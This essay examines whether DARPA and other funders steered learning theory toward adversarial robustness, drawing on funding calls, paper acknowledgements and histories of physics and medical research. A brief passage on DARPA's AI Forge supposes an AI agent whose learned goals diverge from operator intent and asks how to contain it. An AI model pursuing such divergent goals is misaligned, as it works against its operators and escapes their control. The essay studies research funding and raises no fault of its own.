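Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, an attack cuts this to 10%, the baseline defense brings it back to 40%, and a new defense brings it back to 58%. The attack cost 80 points and the new defense recovered 48 of them, so DFOM is 48/80, or 0.6. The baseline recovered 30 points, so DIBD is 48/30, or 1.6. The program ran in three phases over four years, with rising targets:

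| Phase | Images: DFOM and DIBD above | Sound and video: DFOM and DIBD above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.3 and 1.3 |
| 2 (18 months) | 0.7 and 2 | 0.7 and 10 |
| 3 (18 months) | 0.95 and 3 | 0.95 and 100 |

The defense in the example would meet both targets for the first phase and miss both for the second. Even if it restored all 80 points, it would not meet the final targets, because its DIBD would be 80/30, or about 2.7, which is below 3. In general, a defense that restores all the lost accuracy has a DIBD of (N − P)/(B − P). This exceeds 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and it exceeds 100 only if the baseline recovers less than 1%. The targets for sound and video were therefore achievable only if existing defenses there recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

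Neither score is a worst-case guarantee, despite the word "guaranteeing" in the program's name. M is the system's accuracy against the attacks the evaluators ran. DARPA told teams to rely on published attacks and did not allow them to develop new ones for the project, though the testbed's builders were to add attacks as other people published them. A defense could score 0.95 and then fail completely against an attack published a month later. Certified robustness rules out such failures for attacks within its size limit, but it did not count toward these scores.

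The formulas also don't measure how the defended system performs when it isn't under attack, so a defense could make a classifier worse on ordinary images without lowering either score. DARPA listed other measures, including false alarms, computing time and energy use, and warned that a defense might meet its target but need too many resources to be practical. But accuracy under attack was the priority, and a team working toward the published targets would have had little reason to study ordinary generalization.

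### What the program produced

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced a collection of free tools from GARD. The main one was Armory, a testbed for running known attacks against a defense under repeatable conditions. It drew on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD's researchers extended. The collection also included a set of images for studying physical patches that fool object detectors, and a set of defenses from Google that were already known to be broken, so that people could practice finding the faults.

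The broken defenses addressed a common problem. Developers often believed a defense would work against many attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it. Bruce Draper, who then ran the program, wanted the field to learn from cryptography, where people improve their systems by letting others try to break them.

In some results from the testbed, the existing defenses achieved little. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports attacks that use a patch to make an object detector report what the attacker wants. One attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without the baseline defense. Another succeeded 56% of the time without it and 61% with it, in a test of 100 cases. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, one attack raised a speech recognizer's word error rate from 10% to 27%. With the baseline defense, the error rate was higher both under attack (36%) and on untouched recordings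 (13%).

These figures describe reference defenses, not the ones GARD's teams later built, so they show where the program started. They also expose a flaw in DIBD. If we take accuracy to be 100 minus the word error rate, then N is 90, P is 73 and B is 64. The baseline lowered accuracy, so B − P is −9, and any defense that helped would get a negative DIBD. For example, a new defense that raised accuracy to 85 would restore 12 of the 17 lost points, for a DFOM of 0.71, but its DIBD would be −1.3.

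The final results are less well documented. In March 2024, the DARPA official Matt Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. Turek gave no figures, and the agency's own summary, DARPA's *GARD*, lists the tools without scores against the targets. Other researchers can use the tools, but the claim that the defenses are strong rests on Turek's description.

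DefenseScoop also reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. The $10 million is roughly what six or seven MURI teams receive in a year, which is a lot for a specialized branch of theory, although GARD's budget also had to cover software and testing. It is small compared with the more than $2 billion DARPA says it has invested since 2018 through AI Next, its campaign to advance AI for national security.

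### Requests for theories of generalization

Defense agencies kept asking for theories of ordinary learning, not only for robustness. In *Fun LoL to Teach Machines How to Learn More Efficiently* (2016), almost three years before its robustness program GARD, DARPA sought mathematical frameworks for the fundamental limits of learning. It wanted to know how many examples a system needs to reach a given accuracy, and how close a given algorithm comes to the best possible performance. It also asked whether the program that had just beaten a Go champion could have done so with fewer than 30 million training moves.

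DARPA modeled its request for information on Claude Shannon's theorem in communications, which gives the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information almost without error. DARPA asked about noise and mistakes in training data but not about errors someone had inserted deliberately. Its military motive was that the Defense Department often has little training data for its specialized systems and can't spend long on trial and error. A request for information commits an agency to less than a call for proposals does, though DARPA's *Fundamental Limits of Learning* lists this one as a program.

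DARPA issued a full solicitation for *Learning with Less Labels (LwLL)* in August 2018, six months before GARD's. It sought to cut the number of labeled examples needed to train a model by a factor of at least a million. Companies could pay people online to label their data, but the military often could not do this with sensitive material. DARPA estimated that labeling such data could cost 100 times as much and take 50 times as long.

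Half of the program's technical plan was theoretical. DARPA asked for proofs of how much labeled data a given problem requires, and it suggested extending PAC learning and VC theory. DARPA therefore had a military reason to fund classical learning theory that was unrelated to an enemy who doctors images. This request is the most direct evidence in these documents that a defense agency wanted work on the PAC model, but it came 34 years after Valiant's paper.

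DARPA wanted tight bounds for particular classes of problems and ways to measure the complexity of the data themselves. Tightening a PAC bound usually means taking account of the data's actual distribution instead of the worst one. DARPA planned to assess the theorists by how tight their bounds were and by the number and quality of their peer-reviewed articles. If this funding steered anyone, it was probably toward explaining ordinary learning.

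The Navy went further in its fiscal year 2020 MURI topic, "Mathematical Methods for Deep Learning". The Office of Naval Research said that nobody had the mathematical tools to understand deep learning's successes. It was unclear which concepts a deep network could learn, or why stochastic gradient descent, a simple training method, found such good solutions. Testing could not show how a system would behave in conditions absent from its training. The Navy therefore wanted tools for "analyzing what the agent has learned" and for predicting its behavior.

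The solicitation also asked how to design a cost function, the quantity that training minimizes, to prevent a system from learning "behaviors detrimental to the user's goals". This is close to the problem of learned goals, and the solicitation dates from the period when the robustness literature was growing fast. The request was still for methods "with provable guarantees", so the preference for guarantees appears here too, though on a different subject. According to the Department of Defense's *FY2020 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2020), the award went to Richard Baraniuk for the project "Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning". The Navy had allowed up to $1.5 million a year for five years.

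The Army's topic on adversarial machine learning appeared in the same call. PRECISE Center's *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks (ARO MURI)* describes an Army-funded MURI project on machine learning modeled on how children learn. The project's adversarial inputs include changing environments as well as tampered images, which shows how loosely researchers can use the word "adversarial". Under GARD's rules, a good part of that work might have counted as general robustness and been ineligible. Counting the word to measure the Pentagon's interest in enemies would therefore include some work on ordinary change.

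"Guarantee" is similarly ambiguous. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (June 2024) called for "mathematical guarantees" on the performance of generative AI. The program, known as AIQ, concerns what test results can tell us about untested cases. The usual question about generalization starts from training data instead, but neither question involves an attacker.

DARPA divided the problem into three levels. The lowest is predicting how a model will do on specific problems. The next is predicting how it will do on whole classes of problems that draw on related abilities. The highest is determining which kind of model will do best on a given class of problems, such as logical reasoning. DARPA expected mathematicians to derive results about generalization and a separate group to check them on openly available models, including Llama.

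For specific problems, DARPA suggested holding back some test items and predicting a model's results on them from its results on the rest. The prediction has to fall within 5% of the measured value, so if a model scores 80% on the held-back items, a prediction between 76% and 84% would pass. This standard is demanding, but meeting it does not guarantee worst-case performance. A model could score exactly as predicted and still fail every time on some rare kind of question, or whenever someone altered the input to fool it.

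Some of the mathematics DARPA suggested could apply to both generalization and robustness. The first tool on its list was Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. This limit can help predict a model's behavior on cases close to the tested ones and help prove that small alterations to an input will not change the answer. An AIQ grant might therefore produce theorems that look like robustness theory, even though DARPA had asked about generalization.

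Together, the calls support a narrower version of the claim about what agencies wanted. The Pentagon repeatedly asked for mathematical assurance, and in GARD it specifically asked for protection against adversaries. But in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2024 it also asked for theories of how learning systems generalize. The documents do not show how much money theorists received under each kind of request, so spending could have heavily favored one kind even if the calls covered both.

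### AI Forge

In June 2026, DARPA openly said it wanted to steer research. Its *AI Forge* is a guide to a joint program with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing and standards. *AI Forge* argues that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security needs. NSF says university-led teams are to develop proposals that match the guide's 15 research challenges.

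The guide sets a broader research direction than GARD. In it, DARPA lists interpretability (the study of why AI systems behave as they do) and methods for keeping systems under control as priorities alongside adversarial robustness. The interpretability challenges include tracing how an AI agent forms goals and plans. DARPA also names goal misgeneralization as a cause of AI failures, which explicitly puts learned goals on a defense agency's research agenda.

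DARPA, however, defines the term unusually, as a learned capability that works in training and then "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. The term usually means that the capability survives and only the goal is wrong. For example, a robot that stumbles in an unfamiliar building has lost a capability, while one that walks confidently to the wrong room may have learned the wrong goal. A team could address the problem as DARPA defines it by making systems more reliable in new conditions, without learning anything about the systems' goals. Elsewhere in the guide, DARPA does describe an agent whose "learned goals diverge from operator intent", but it asks for secure ways to contain such an agent, not for an account of how the goals arose.

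## Publication dates and funding acknowledgements: who paid for which theory

DARPA's documents show what the agency wanted from researchers. Publication dates can show whether researchers were already doing it, and acknowledgements often show who funded them. If defense money steered theorists toward guarantees against adversaries, it should have arrived before the main ideas, and the people who had those ideas should have depended on it.

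### From a puzzle to a DARPA program, 2012 to 2019

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls a 2012 email about work by Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, on images that fool neural networks. Battista Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks in 2013. Late that year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". Its seven authors worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, and named no funder.

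Their paper describes no attacker. Half of it asks whether single units inside a network stand for anything meaningful. The other half asks how smoothly a network's answers vary as an image changes. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

"Intriguing properties of neural networks", the paper that named adversarial examples, used a worst-case search because random changes hardly ever find these failures. It raised the question of why altered images that look the same can confuse a network that generalizes so well to new images. It also suggested that training on adversarial examples might improve generalization, and reported early signs that it did. The paper therefore treated adversarial examples as a clue to how networks generalize,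 the subject they supposedly crowded out later.

According to Goodfellow, few researchers cared about classifiers' mistakes on altered pictures before about 2013 because classifiers still made so many mistakes on ordinary ones. Once the best networks began to match people on some benchmarks, a failure on a barely altered picture became surprising. This is only one participant's recollection, but it explains why interest began then without reference to funding.

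In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues, all at Google, turned the puzzle into a scored test that counts a network's errors when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote down the formula for robust risk and trained networks to minimize it. They connected it to robust optimization, a branch of mathematics they noted was already decades old, and cited three of Wald's works. Private money funded the oldest of these, his 1939 paper.

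Within months, two papers showed how to train networks with certificates of robustness: Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). By the summer of 2018, Goodfellow was warning an audience of security researchers that the standard test did not model real threats, and Gilmer and colleagues soon made the same case at length. DARPA issued its GARD solicitation in February 2019, after researchers had discovered adversarial examples, settled on a way to measure robustness to them, proved the first certificates and begun to argue about whether they were working on the wrong problem.

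GARD therefore came too late to have started this work, but the military was involved before GARD began. Ananthram Swami of the US Army Research Laboratory co-authored two prominent 2016 papers, one on attacks and one on a defense called distillation. Wong and Kolter had a DARPA grant.

### What the acknowledgements name

| Paper | Date | Authors' institutions | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 | Google, Facebook, New York University, University of Montreal | None |
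| Mądry and colleagues | June 2017 | MIT | National Science Foundation (NSF), Google, Sloan fellowship |
| Wong and Kolter | November 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | DARPA |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 2017, published 2018 | Stanford | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Hertz Foundation, NSF |
| Gilmer and colleagues | July 2018 | Google, Princeton | None |

Only one of the five papers names a defense agency. Two have authors who worked at Google, and a third has authors who received Google fellowships. If being named in an acknowledgement proved influence, the case for Google's influence would be stronger than the case for DARPA's.

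The papers by Wong and Kolter and by Raghunathan and colleagues are useful to compare because the two groups solved nearly the same problem at nearly the same time with different sponsors. Both groups sought an upper bound on a network's error under any attack within a size limit. They used the same dataset of handwritten digits and allowed each pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range. Raghunathan and colleagues call the two projects "parallel and independent work" and say that Wong and Kolter's paper appeared shortly after the first version of their own.

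DARPA funded Wong and Kolter's paper, while two nonprofits and some fellowships funded the Stanford group's. Without DARPA's funding, certificates of this kind would still have appeared in 2017, from Stanford. Evidence about what would have happened without a grant is rarely this good, but it covers only one result, and DARPA's money may still have improved that result. Wong and Kolter's method worked on deeper networks, and their best network had a guaranteed error of at most 5.8%, against 35% for the Stanford group's. Most of that difference seems to have come from the network rather than the method, since the bound was 26% when Wong and Kolter applied their method to the Stanford group's design.

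Wong and Kolter also wrote that researchers needed to go beyond simple limits on the size of a change. They mentioned manufactured glasses that had fooled face recognition software and slightly rotated images that had fooled networks. DARPA raised the same objection to size limits in its GARD solicitation. At least on this point, the agency seems to have been repeating what researchers, including its own grantees, had already said.

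Even where a paper names a grant, the grant may have been for something else. The NSF numbers its awards by year, and one that supported Mądry and colleagues dates from 2011, two years before anyone had described adversarial examples in print, so it can't have been for studying them. Wong and Kolter's DARPA award was for young faculty members, and its number dates it to fiscal year 2017, shortly before their paper, but the acknowledgement doesn't give its topic. DARPA may have asked for robust networks, or it may have backed a promising young professor who then chose the subject. A DARPA grant can also free up other money. If it pays one student, the professor can use an unrestricted gift to pay another, whose papers won't mention DARPA.

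A missing funding acknowledgement is even harder to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues name no funder, presumably because companies were paying several of them, but four of the seven had university posts and could have had grants they didn't mention. Raghunathan and colleagues list their funders in the published conference version of their paper, but another version goes straight from the discussion to the references. A researcher using that version could easily have recorded no funders.

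Omissions like these are common elsewhere in AI. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar systems, from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only 15.3% of the papers gave the country and agency that funded them. Among papers that gave the type of funder, about 85% were funded by a government.

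The true share of papers with funding information is probably higher, because Hao and colleagues extracted the details with a language model that missed some of them. In a sample that people also checked, the model found the number of processors used in 116 papers, while people found it in 172. If the model missed funding statements at the same rate, about 23% of papers had one. These papers are not in learning theory, and university theorists may be more careful about crediting grants. But if theorists leave out funding statements about as often, a survey that counted every paper without one as free of defense money would be badly wrong.

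The choice of papers also matters. Adding Swami's two papers to the table would give two of its seven entries an Army scientist as a co-author, and the military would look much more prominent. Five well-known papers can show that important work on robustness went ahead without acknowledged defense money, but not what share of the field depended on it.

They also cannot show whether defense agencies favored robustness over ordinary generalization, because all five are about robustness. The Navy's 2020 award to Richard Baraniuk is better evidence for that comparison because it paid for theory about ordinary training. In the same year, the NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, backed two large university collaborations on the theory of deep learning. Theorists of generalization therefore had both military and civilian sponsors, although the amounts remain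 unknown.

### Guarantees for civilian reasons

The nonprofits that supported the Stanford certificates have no military mission. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, and Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker with a long interest in risks from advanced AI. Their support for Raghunathan and colleagues shows that people worried about AI itself, rather than about a military enemy, could also want proofs of robustness against adversaries.

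Raghunathan and colleagues, too, give civilian reasons for wanting certificates. They mention air traffic control, self-driving cars and internet traffic routing, and point out that robotics engineers already use certificates of stability routinely. They hoped that researchers could train networks to be easy to verify, much as programmers can write software with verification in mind. An engineer accountable for a system's failures has good reason to want a network that can be verified, whether or not anyone is trying to cause those failures.

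The grants complicate the last part of the claim, that robustness work took something away from alignment research, because the Pentagon was not the only funder that favored robustness. If studying small changes to images was a distraction from studying learned goals, some of the funders most concerned about alignment paid for it. They may have been mistaken, or they may have seen robustness as a tractable first step toward systems that behave well in unfamiliar conditions.

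Civilian government agencies later asked for guarantees too. In 2023 the NSF opened a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy as a partner. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) followed with Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Both programs came too late to have influenced the papers in the table. They are also weaker evidence than the Stanford grants because guarantees were an established part of AI research by 2023, and defense money might have helped establish them. The British government also partly modeled ARIA on DARPA, so the two agencies' priorities are not entirely independent.

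### A problem that was easy to score

Researchers in the field have said that small perturbations became popular because they made a convenient test, an explanation that doesn't involve any funder.

People have already labeled the images in a standard test set, but an attacker can submit any image, and paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues got around this shortage of labels by assuming that any image close enough to a labeled one has the same label. A computer can then generate thousands of altered images and check the network's answers without human help. Goodfellow later called this a "toy game" and compared it to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient.

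The assumption works only with a suitable measure of distance, and Goodfellow's comparison of handwritten digits shows why he preferred to measure the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the closest pair of different digits he found was a 4 and a 9 that are 2.83 apart in straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). But random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 and leaves it legible. A straight-line limit large enough to allow this noise would therefore also let an attacker turn some 4s into 9s.

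Measuring by the largest single-pixel change puts these cases in the right order. The noise measures 0.3, while the closest two different digits are 0.76 apart. A limit of 0.3 therefore allows a lot of noise without reaching any other digit in the comparison. Mądry and colleagues used this limit.

Goodfellow says that the limit on perturbation size was not meant to keep changes invisible, though many people assume it was. He says he would prefer to test networks on every possible image if he had a way to label them all. The limit should be as large as it can be without changing the right answer. On this view, it marked how far researchers could stray from their labeled data and still know the answer, and was never meant to describe an attacker.

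Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, say Goodfellow and his co-authors on the toy problem hoped a solution to it would carry over to other problems. Instead, the problem itself spread, and by July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues had found nearly the same rules in well over fifty papers on defenses. They took this as a sign that measurable rules make follow-up research easier. A student could download the images and try to beat the published number without consulting anyone who had faced a real attack.

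The early observations came with no security motive. Many later papers on defenses did claim one, but Gilmer and colleagues thought the claims were weak. They went through the usual examples: altered stop signs, disguised malware, face recognition, license plates and forged checks. In each case a real attacker would have had an easier option. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. The forged checks came from the distillation paper, which illustrated the danger with bank fraud even though Swami, an Army scientist, co-wrote it.

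These examples are nearly all civilian. Gilmer and colleagues called the altered stop sign perhaps the most common motivating scenario in the literature, and seven months later DARPA used it to explain why it was starting GARD. DARPA could have come up with the example itself, but it looks more like the agency borrowed it from the field than the other way around.

The standard score was a poor way to pursue security, if that had been the main aim. Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had yet defeated under the usual rules. First, they changed only the background, not the digit or the pixels next to it. The changes were obvious and far larger than the rules allow, but anyone could still read the digit. The classifier got every image wrong. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle,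 and typically needed only six tries to cause a mistake. A customer who had to keep real attackers out would have noticed these weaknesses quickly and asked for a different test.

The score was also hard to compute correctly. Finding the worst allowed change is intractable in general, so researchers ran whatever attack they had, and a weak attack made a defense look stronger than it was. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by 0.7 of its range. But an attacker who can change each pixel by just over half its range can turn every image the same uniform gray. No classifier can tell those images apart, so the real accuracy against a capable attacker must have been far below 70%.

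Later work showed that 18 published defenses were weaker than their inventors had reported. This probably helped the literature grow, since each broken defense could produce one paper that broke it and another that proposed a replacement. The failures also gave researchers with no military ties a reason to want proofs, because a certificate covers all attacks within the limit.

Convenience explains why researchers chose the problem better than it explains how much work they did on it, since somebody still had to pay the students. Convenience and funding can also reinforce each other, because a funder that counts publications, as DARPA did in GARD, will tend to be pleased with a problem that produces them. Gilmer and colleagues are a better source on what Goodfellow intended than on why dozens of other groups followed. Some of those groups may have taken up the problem because it was easy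 to score, and others because the word "security" helped in a grant application, but their papers would look much the same.

### The case for continuing

In their 2023 defense of this research, Mangal and colleagues acknowledged that companies were deploying models still vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that few used certified defenses. But they argued that small perturbations have the advantage that researchers can describe them precisely.

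A proof needs an exact description of what the attacker may do, and no formula captures "any change that leaves the picture looking the same to a person." Researchers could train a second network to detect whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker could then fool both networks, making the certificate worthless. A limit on pixel changes is crude, but it can support a proof. Mangal and colleagues largely agree with Gilmer and colleagues about why the field chose this problem, but they disagree about whether it was a good choice.

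They also argue that the methods extend to other attacks. For example, rotated versions of an image do not fit within a small limit on pixel changes, but a researcher can limit the angle instead and reuse much of the same mathematics. Gilmer and colleagues had reported that training against small perturbations did not seem to protect networks from other kinds of attack, but Mangal and colleagues cite later experiments in which it sometimes did. The claim that the mathematics can be reused is safer than the claim that the protection carries over, since it doesn't require a network trained for one attack to resist another.

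Their strongest argument concerns the many defenses that have been broken. They measure a network by its verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and has certificates for 700 of those. Then no attack within the limit, including any invented later, can push its accuracy on these images below 70%. Testing against known attacks might have suggested 80%, but a new attack could lower that figure. For the guarantee to extend to new images, the true label must not change within the limit, and images with different labels must be at least twice the limit apart.

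Certification is a good answer to the complaint that researchers kept fooling themselves. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about security, because an attacker with a sticker or a bag is outside the limit it covers. Certifying a finished network is also slow. Mangal and colleagues cite tools that took up to five minutes per image and still settled only about 80% of cases on a small network. They therefore recommend training networks to be easy to certify from the start, as Raghunathan and colleagues had hoped to do.

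Most of the paper's authors work at Carnegie Mellon, where the Pentagon supplies a large share of research money, and one works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Neither affiliation shows who paid for the paper, but the second is another sign that some people working on AI risk considered this research useful. The paper also cites evidence that robustness can make a model's decisions easier to interpret and help it generalize. If this evidence is right, robustness research contributed to the study of interpretability and generalization, which it supposedly displaced.

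The estimate of more than 8,000 papers by 2024 was a forecast based on a running list kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. It covers preprints on adversarial robustness of every kind, many of which propose an attack or test a defense without proving anything, so it measures the subject's popularity rather than the amount of worst-case theory.

Much of the growth probably came after GARD began, so the early dates cannot rule out a DARPA contribution to it. As a rough estimate, if GARD spent $10 million in each of its four years, the amount the Pentagon requested for 2024, and produced a paper for every $50,000, it would have funded 800 papers, or a tenth of the total. The real number was probably lower because the program also paid for software and testing. But this estimate covers only papers that DARPA paid for, not those by researchers who took up the subject because GARD's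 free tools made experiments easier or because a large federal program made it look like a safe career choice.

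## Studies of other fields: how far money redirects researchers

The number of people DARPA drew into robustness research without paying them depends on how readily researchers change direction when money becomes available. Nobody seems to have measured this for learning theorists. The closest evidence comes from postwar physics, medical research and natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language.

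### American physics after the war

Physics in the 1940s and 1950s is the most likely case of military money changing a science. The historian Paul Forman argued that it did in his 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics". By his figures, reproduced in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020), the military supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. The share rose even though the civilian NSF had opened in between. Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission as military. It was nominally civilian, but it was responsible for nuclear weapons, and it also paid for most of the large particle accelerators.

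Spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the war. If 98% of the larger sum was military, nonmilitary sources supplied roughly half of the field's entire prewar spending (2% of 25 is 0.5). Physicists who refused military money would have had to share that amount.

Forman claimed that this patronage changed the character of physics as well as its size. He wrote that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while the military saw the work as a means to an end. On this view, physicists could sincerely believe they were following their curiosity while the problems with military uses prospered. Stuart Leslie's 1993 book on MIT and Stanford, discussed in Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War*, similarly argues that military technologies "defined what scientists and engineers studied". Physicists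 at the time acknowledged the connection. Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours over the previous 15 years had had something to do with national security.

Another historian, Daniel Kevles, gives a different account in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990). He agrees that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he describes physics as flourishing and diversifying under them. Branches with direct military uses, such as microelectronics, did well, and so did high-energy particle physics.

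Forman and Kevles mostly agree about the money but differ over what to compare the result with. Forman wrote of "distorting" effects, a word that historians were still arguing over decades later, according to an essay in Berfrois. The word implies that physics would otherwise have taken an undistorted course, which nobody can observe. A civilian budget of the same size might have produced less quantum electronics, but no such budget was available. Kevles's account is compatible with steering, since the military branches of physics may have grown because the military paid for them. It is harder to reconcile with displacement, because other branches grew too.

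Later historians have moved away from the idea that the patron decides the result. *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser, 2010), a survey of this work, concludes that military money made all kinds of research possible without determining what researchers found. For example, a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Scholars also applied game theory, which others had developed to study war, in peace studies and evolutionary biology. These cases concern findings and later uses, however, and a funder with no control over findings can still have a lot of influence over which questions researchers study.

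### Crowded classrooms

Kaiser calls Forman's analysis "dollar determinism" because it does not explain how funding changes ideas. His own explanation draws on how quantum mechanics was taught. In the 1930s, American graduate courses spent time on what the theory meant, including puzzles such as Schrödinger's cat. By the 1950s, most courses had dropped these questions in favor of calculation. In the early 1950s, a Caltech student complained in a shared notebook on oral exams that studying paradoxes had been "of no use in the exam."

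Kaiser found that two obvious explanations for this change failed, though it looks like the sort of change Forman had in mind. War work had not made all the physicists focus only on calculation, since several veterans of the wartime laboratories went back to teaching the philosophical questions. Employers did not seem responsible either, because the style of a department's course did not predict where its students got jobs.

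Class size did predict teaching style. In the mid-1950s, courses that still discussed interpretation averaged about 13 students and gave it about 13% of their material, while courses that concentrated on calculation averaged about 39 students and gave it less than 3%. Kaiser also examined more than 6,000 homework problems in textbooks published between 1949 and 1978. About a tenth of the problems asked for an answer in words while enrollments were growing, compared with nearly half in books published soon after enrollments collapsed around 1970. Large departments also wanted research topics that suited many students. Berkeley denied tenure to Roland Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory, partly because his work could not "readily be used for Ph.D. theses."

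These are correlations, and Kaiser warns against reading the numbers too precisely. Defense policy could still have had an indirect effect. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress paid for thousands of graduate fellowships, only in fields it considered useful for defense. The government may have helped push philosophy out of quantum mechanics courses without any official having a view on how to interpret the theory.

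Something similar could have happened in machine learning, which also grew very quickly. A professor with many students needs problems that each of them can finish, and defending a network against small perturbations was such a problem. But the Pentagon probably contributed much less to the rush into machine learning than to the rush into physics. Students had other reasons to enter the field, including the technology's success and jobs at companies that used it.

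### The price of a new topic in medical research

Historians can show that money and research topics changed together, but an economist has come closer to measuring how money affects the choice of topic. Myers (2020) studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research at universities, in *The Elasticity of Science*. Scientists can propose almost any project in the NIH's open competitions, but the agency also issues requests for applications, which reserve money for topics it has chosen. Myers used data on who answered these requests to estimate how much extra money it takes to persuade scientists to work on an unfamiliar topic.

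The data covered about 140,000 scientists who might have applied and 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a request. Scientists applied in only about one pairing in 1,800. For each pairing, Myers used an algorithm that measures how alike two medical texts are, comparing the request with the scientist's earlier publications. Its formula is:

similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics j of w(j, a) × w(j, b)

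Here w(j, a) is the weight of topic j in document a. It increases with how often the document uses the topic and is divided by the square root of how common the topic is in the whole literature. Both weights in the product are divided by that square root, so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much, other things being equal. Two documents that both discuss a rare virus therefore count as much more alike than two that both mention blood.

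The model predicts a scientist's chance of applying from similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of rivals. Similarity mattered far more than money. Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* reports in an appendix that a one-standard-deviation rise in similarity increased the chance of applying by three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in money, depending on the version of the model. The effect of similarity was concentrated among scientists who were already very close to the topic. Being in the top 1% for similarity had an effect about 100 times as large as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

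Dividing one effect by the other implies that a scientist would need four times as much funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to past work. In an early version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small". He illustrates the scale with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys would be a close next project, and developing a way to monitor genetic changes in viruses a more distant one.

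If learning theorists were equally reluctant, defense funding could not have changed established researchers' work much. It would mostly have attracted people already working on something similar, as it did when DARPA chose the Maryland team for GARD. The economics paper *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) cites Myers's result as evidence that researchers face large costs in adjusting their work.

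But redirecting theorists probably takes less money than redirecting biologists. Medical researchers may need new equipment, and a single instrument can cost more than $100,000, whereas a theorist mainly needs time to learn new mathematics. The topics differ as well. NIH staff told Myers that they used these requests to support areas that scientists had neglected, so the agency was often asking for work that few people wanted to do. By contrast, many researchers were already moving into GARD's subject when DARPA issued its call.

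The money needed to redirect researchers also depends on how far the new topic is from their old one. A theorist who proves bounds on true risk can use many of the same tools to prove bounds on robust risk, so this might be a shorter step than the one whose cost Myers estimated. Studying the goals of trained agents would be a longer step, because it usually requires experiments and a different literature. Modest sums could therefore have moved theorists from ordinary generalization to robustness, as the claim about defense money supposes, even if the same sums could not have moved a virologist to a new topic.

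Myers's method also misses any effect of money on students' choice of a first subject or on a field over decades, because it records only whether scientists who might have applied did so. Students have no earlier publications to depart from, and a long-running program can train people who never have to switch subjects. If defense money shaped learning theory, it may have done so more through students than through their professors.

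### DARPA's yearly metrics

A study of natural language processing, a field closer to learning theory, offers evidence of another way a funder can change research. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in the field, about 70% of them academics, in late 2022 and early 2023. Senior researchers remembered a small field in which DARPA provided "patient money" that required no deliverables, and people judged a system by watching a demonstration and asking whether a machine had ever done that before.

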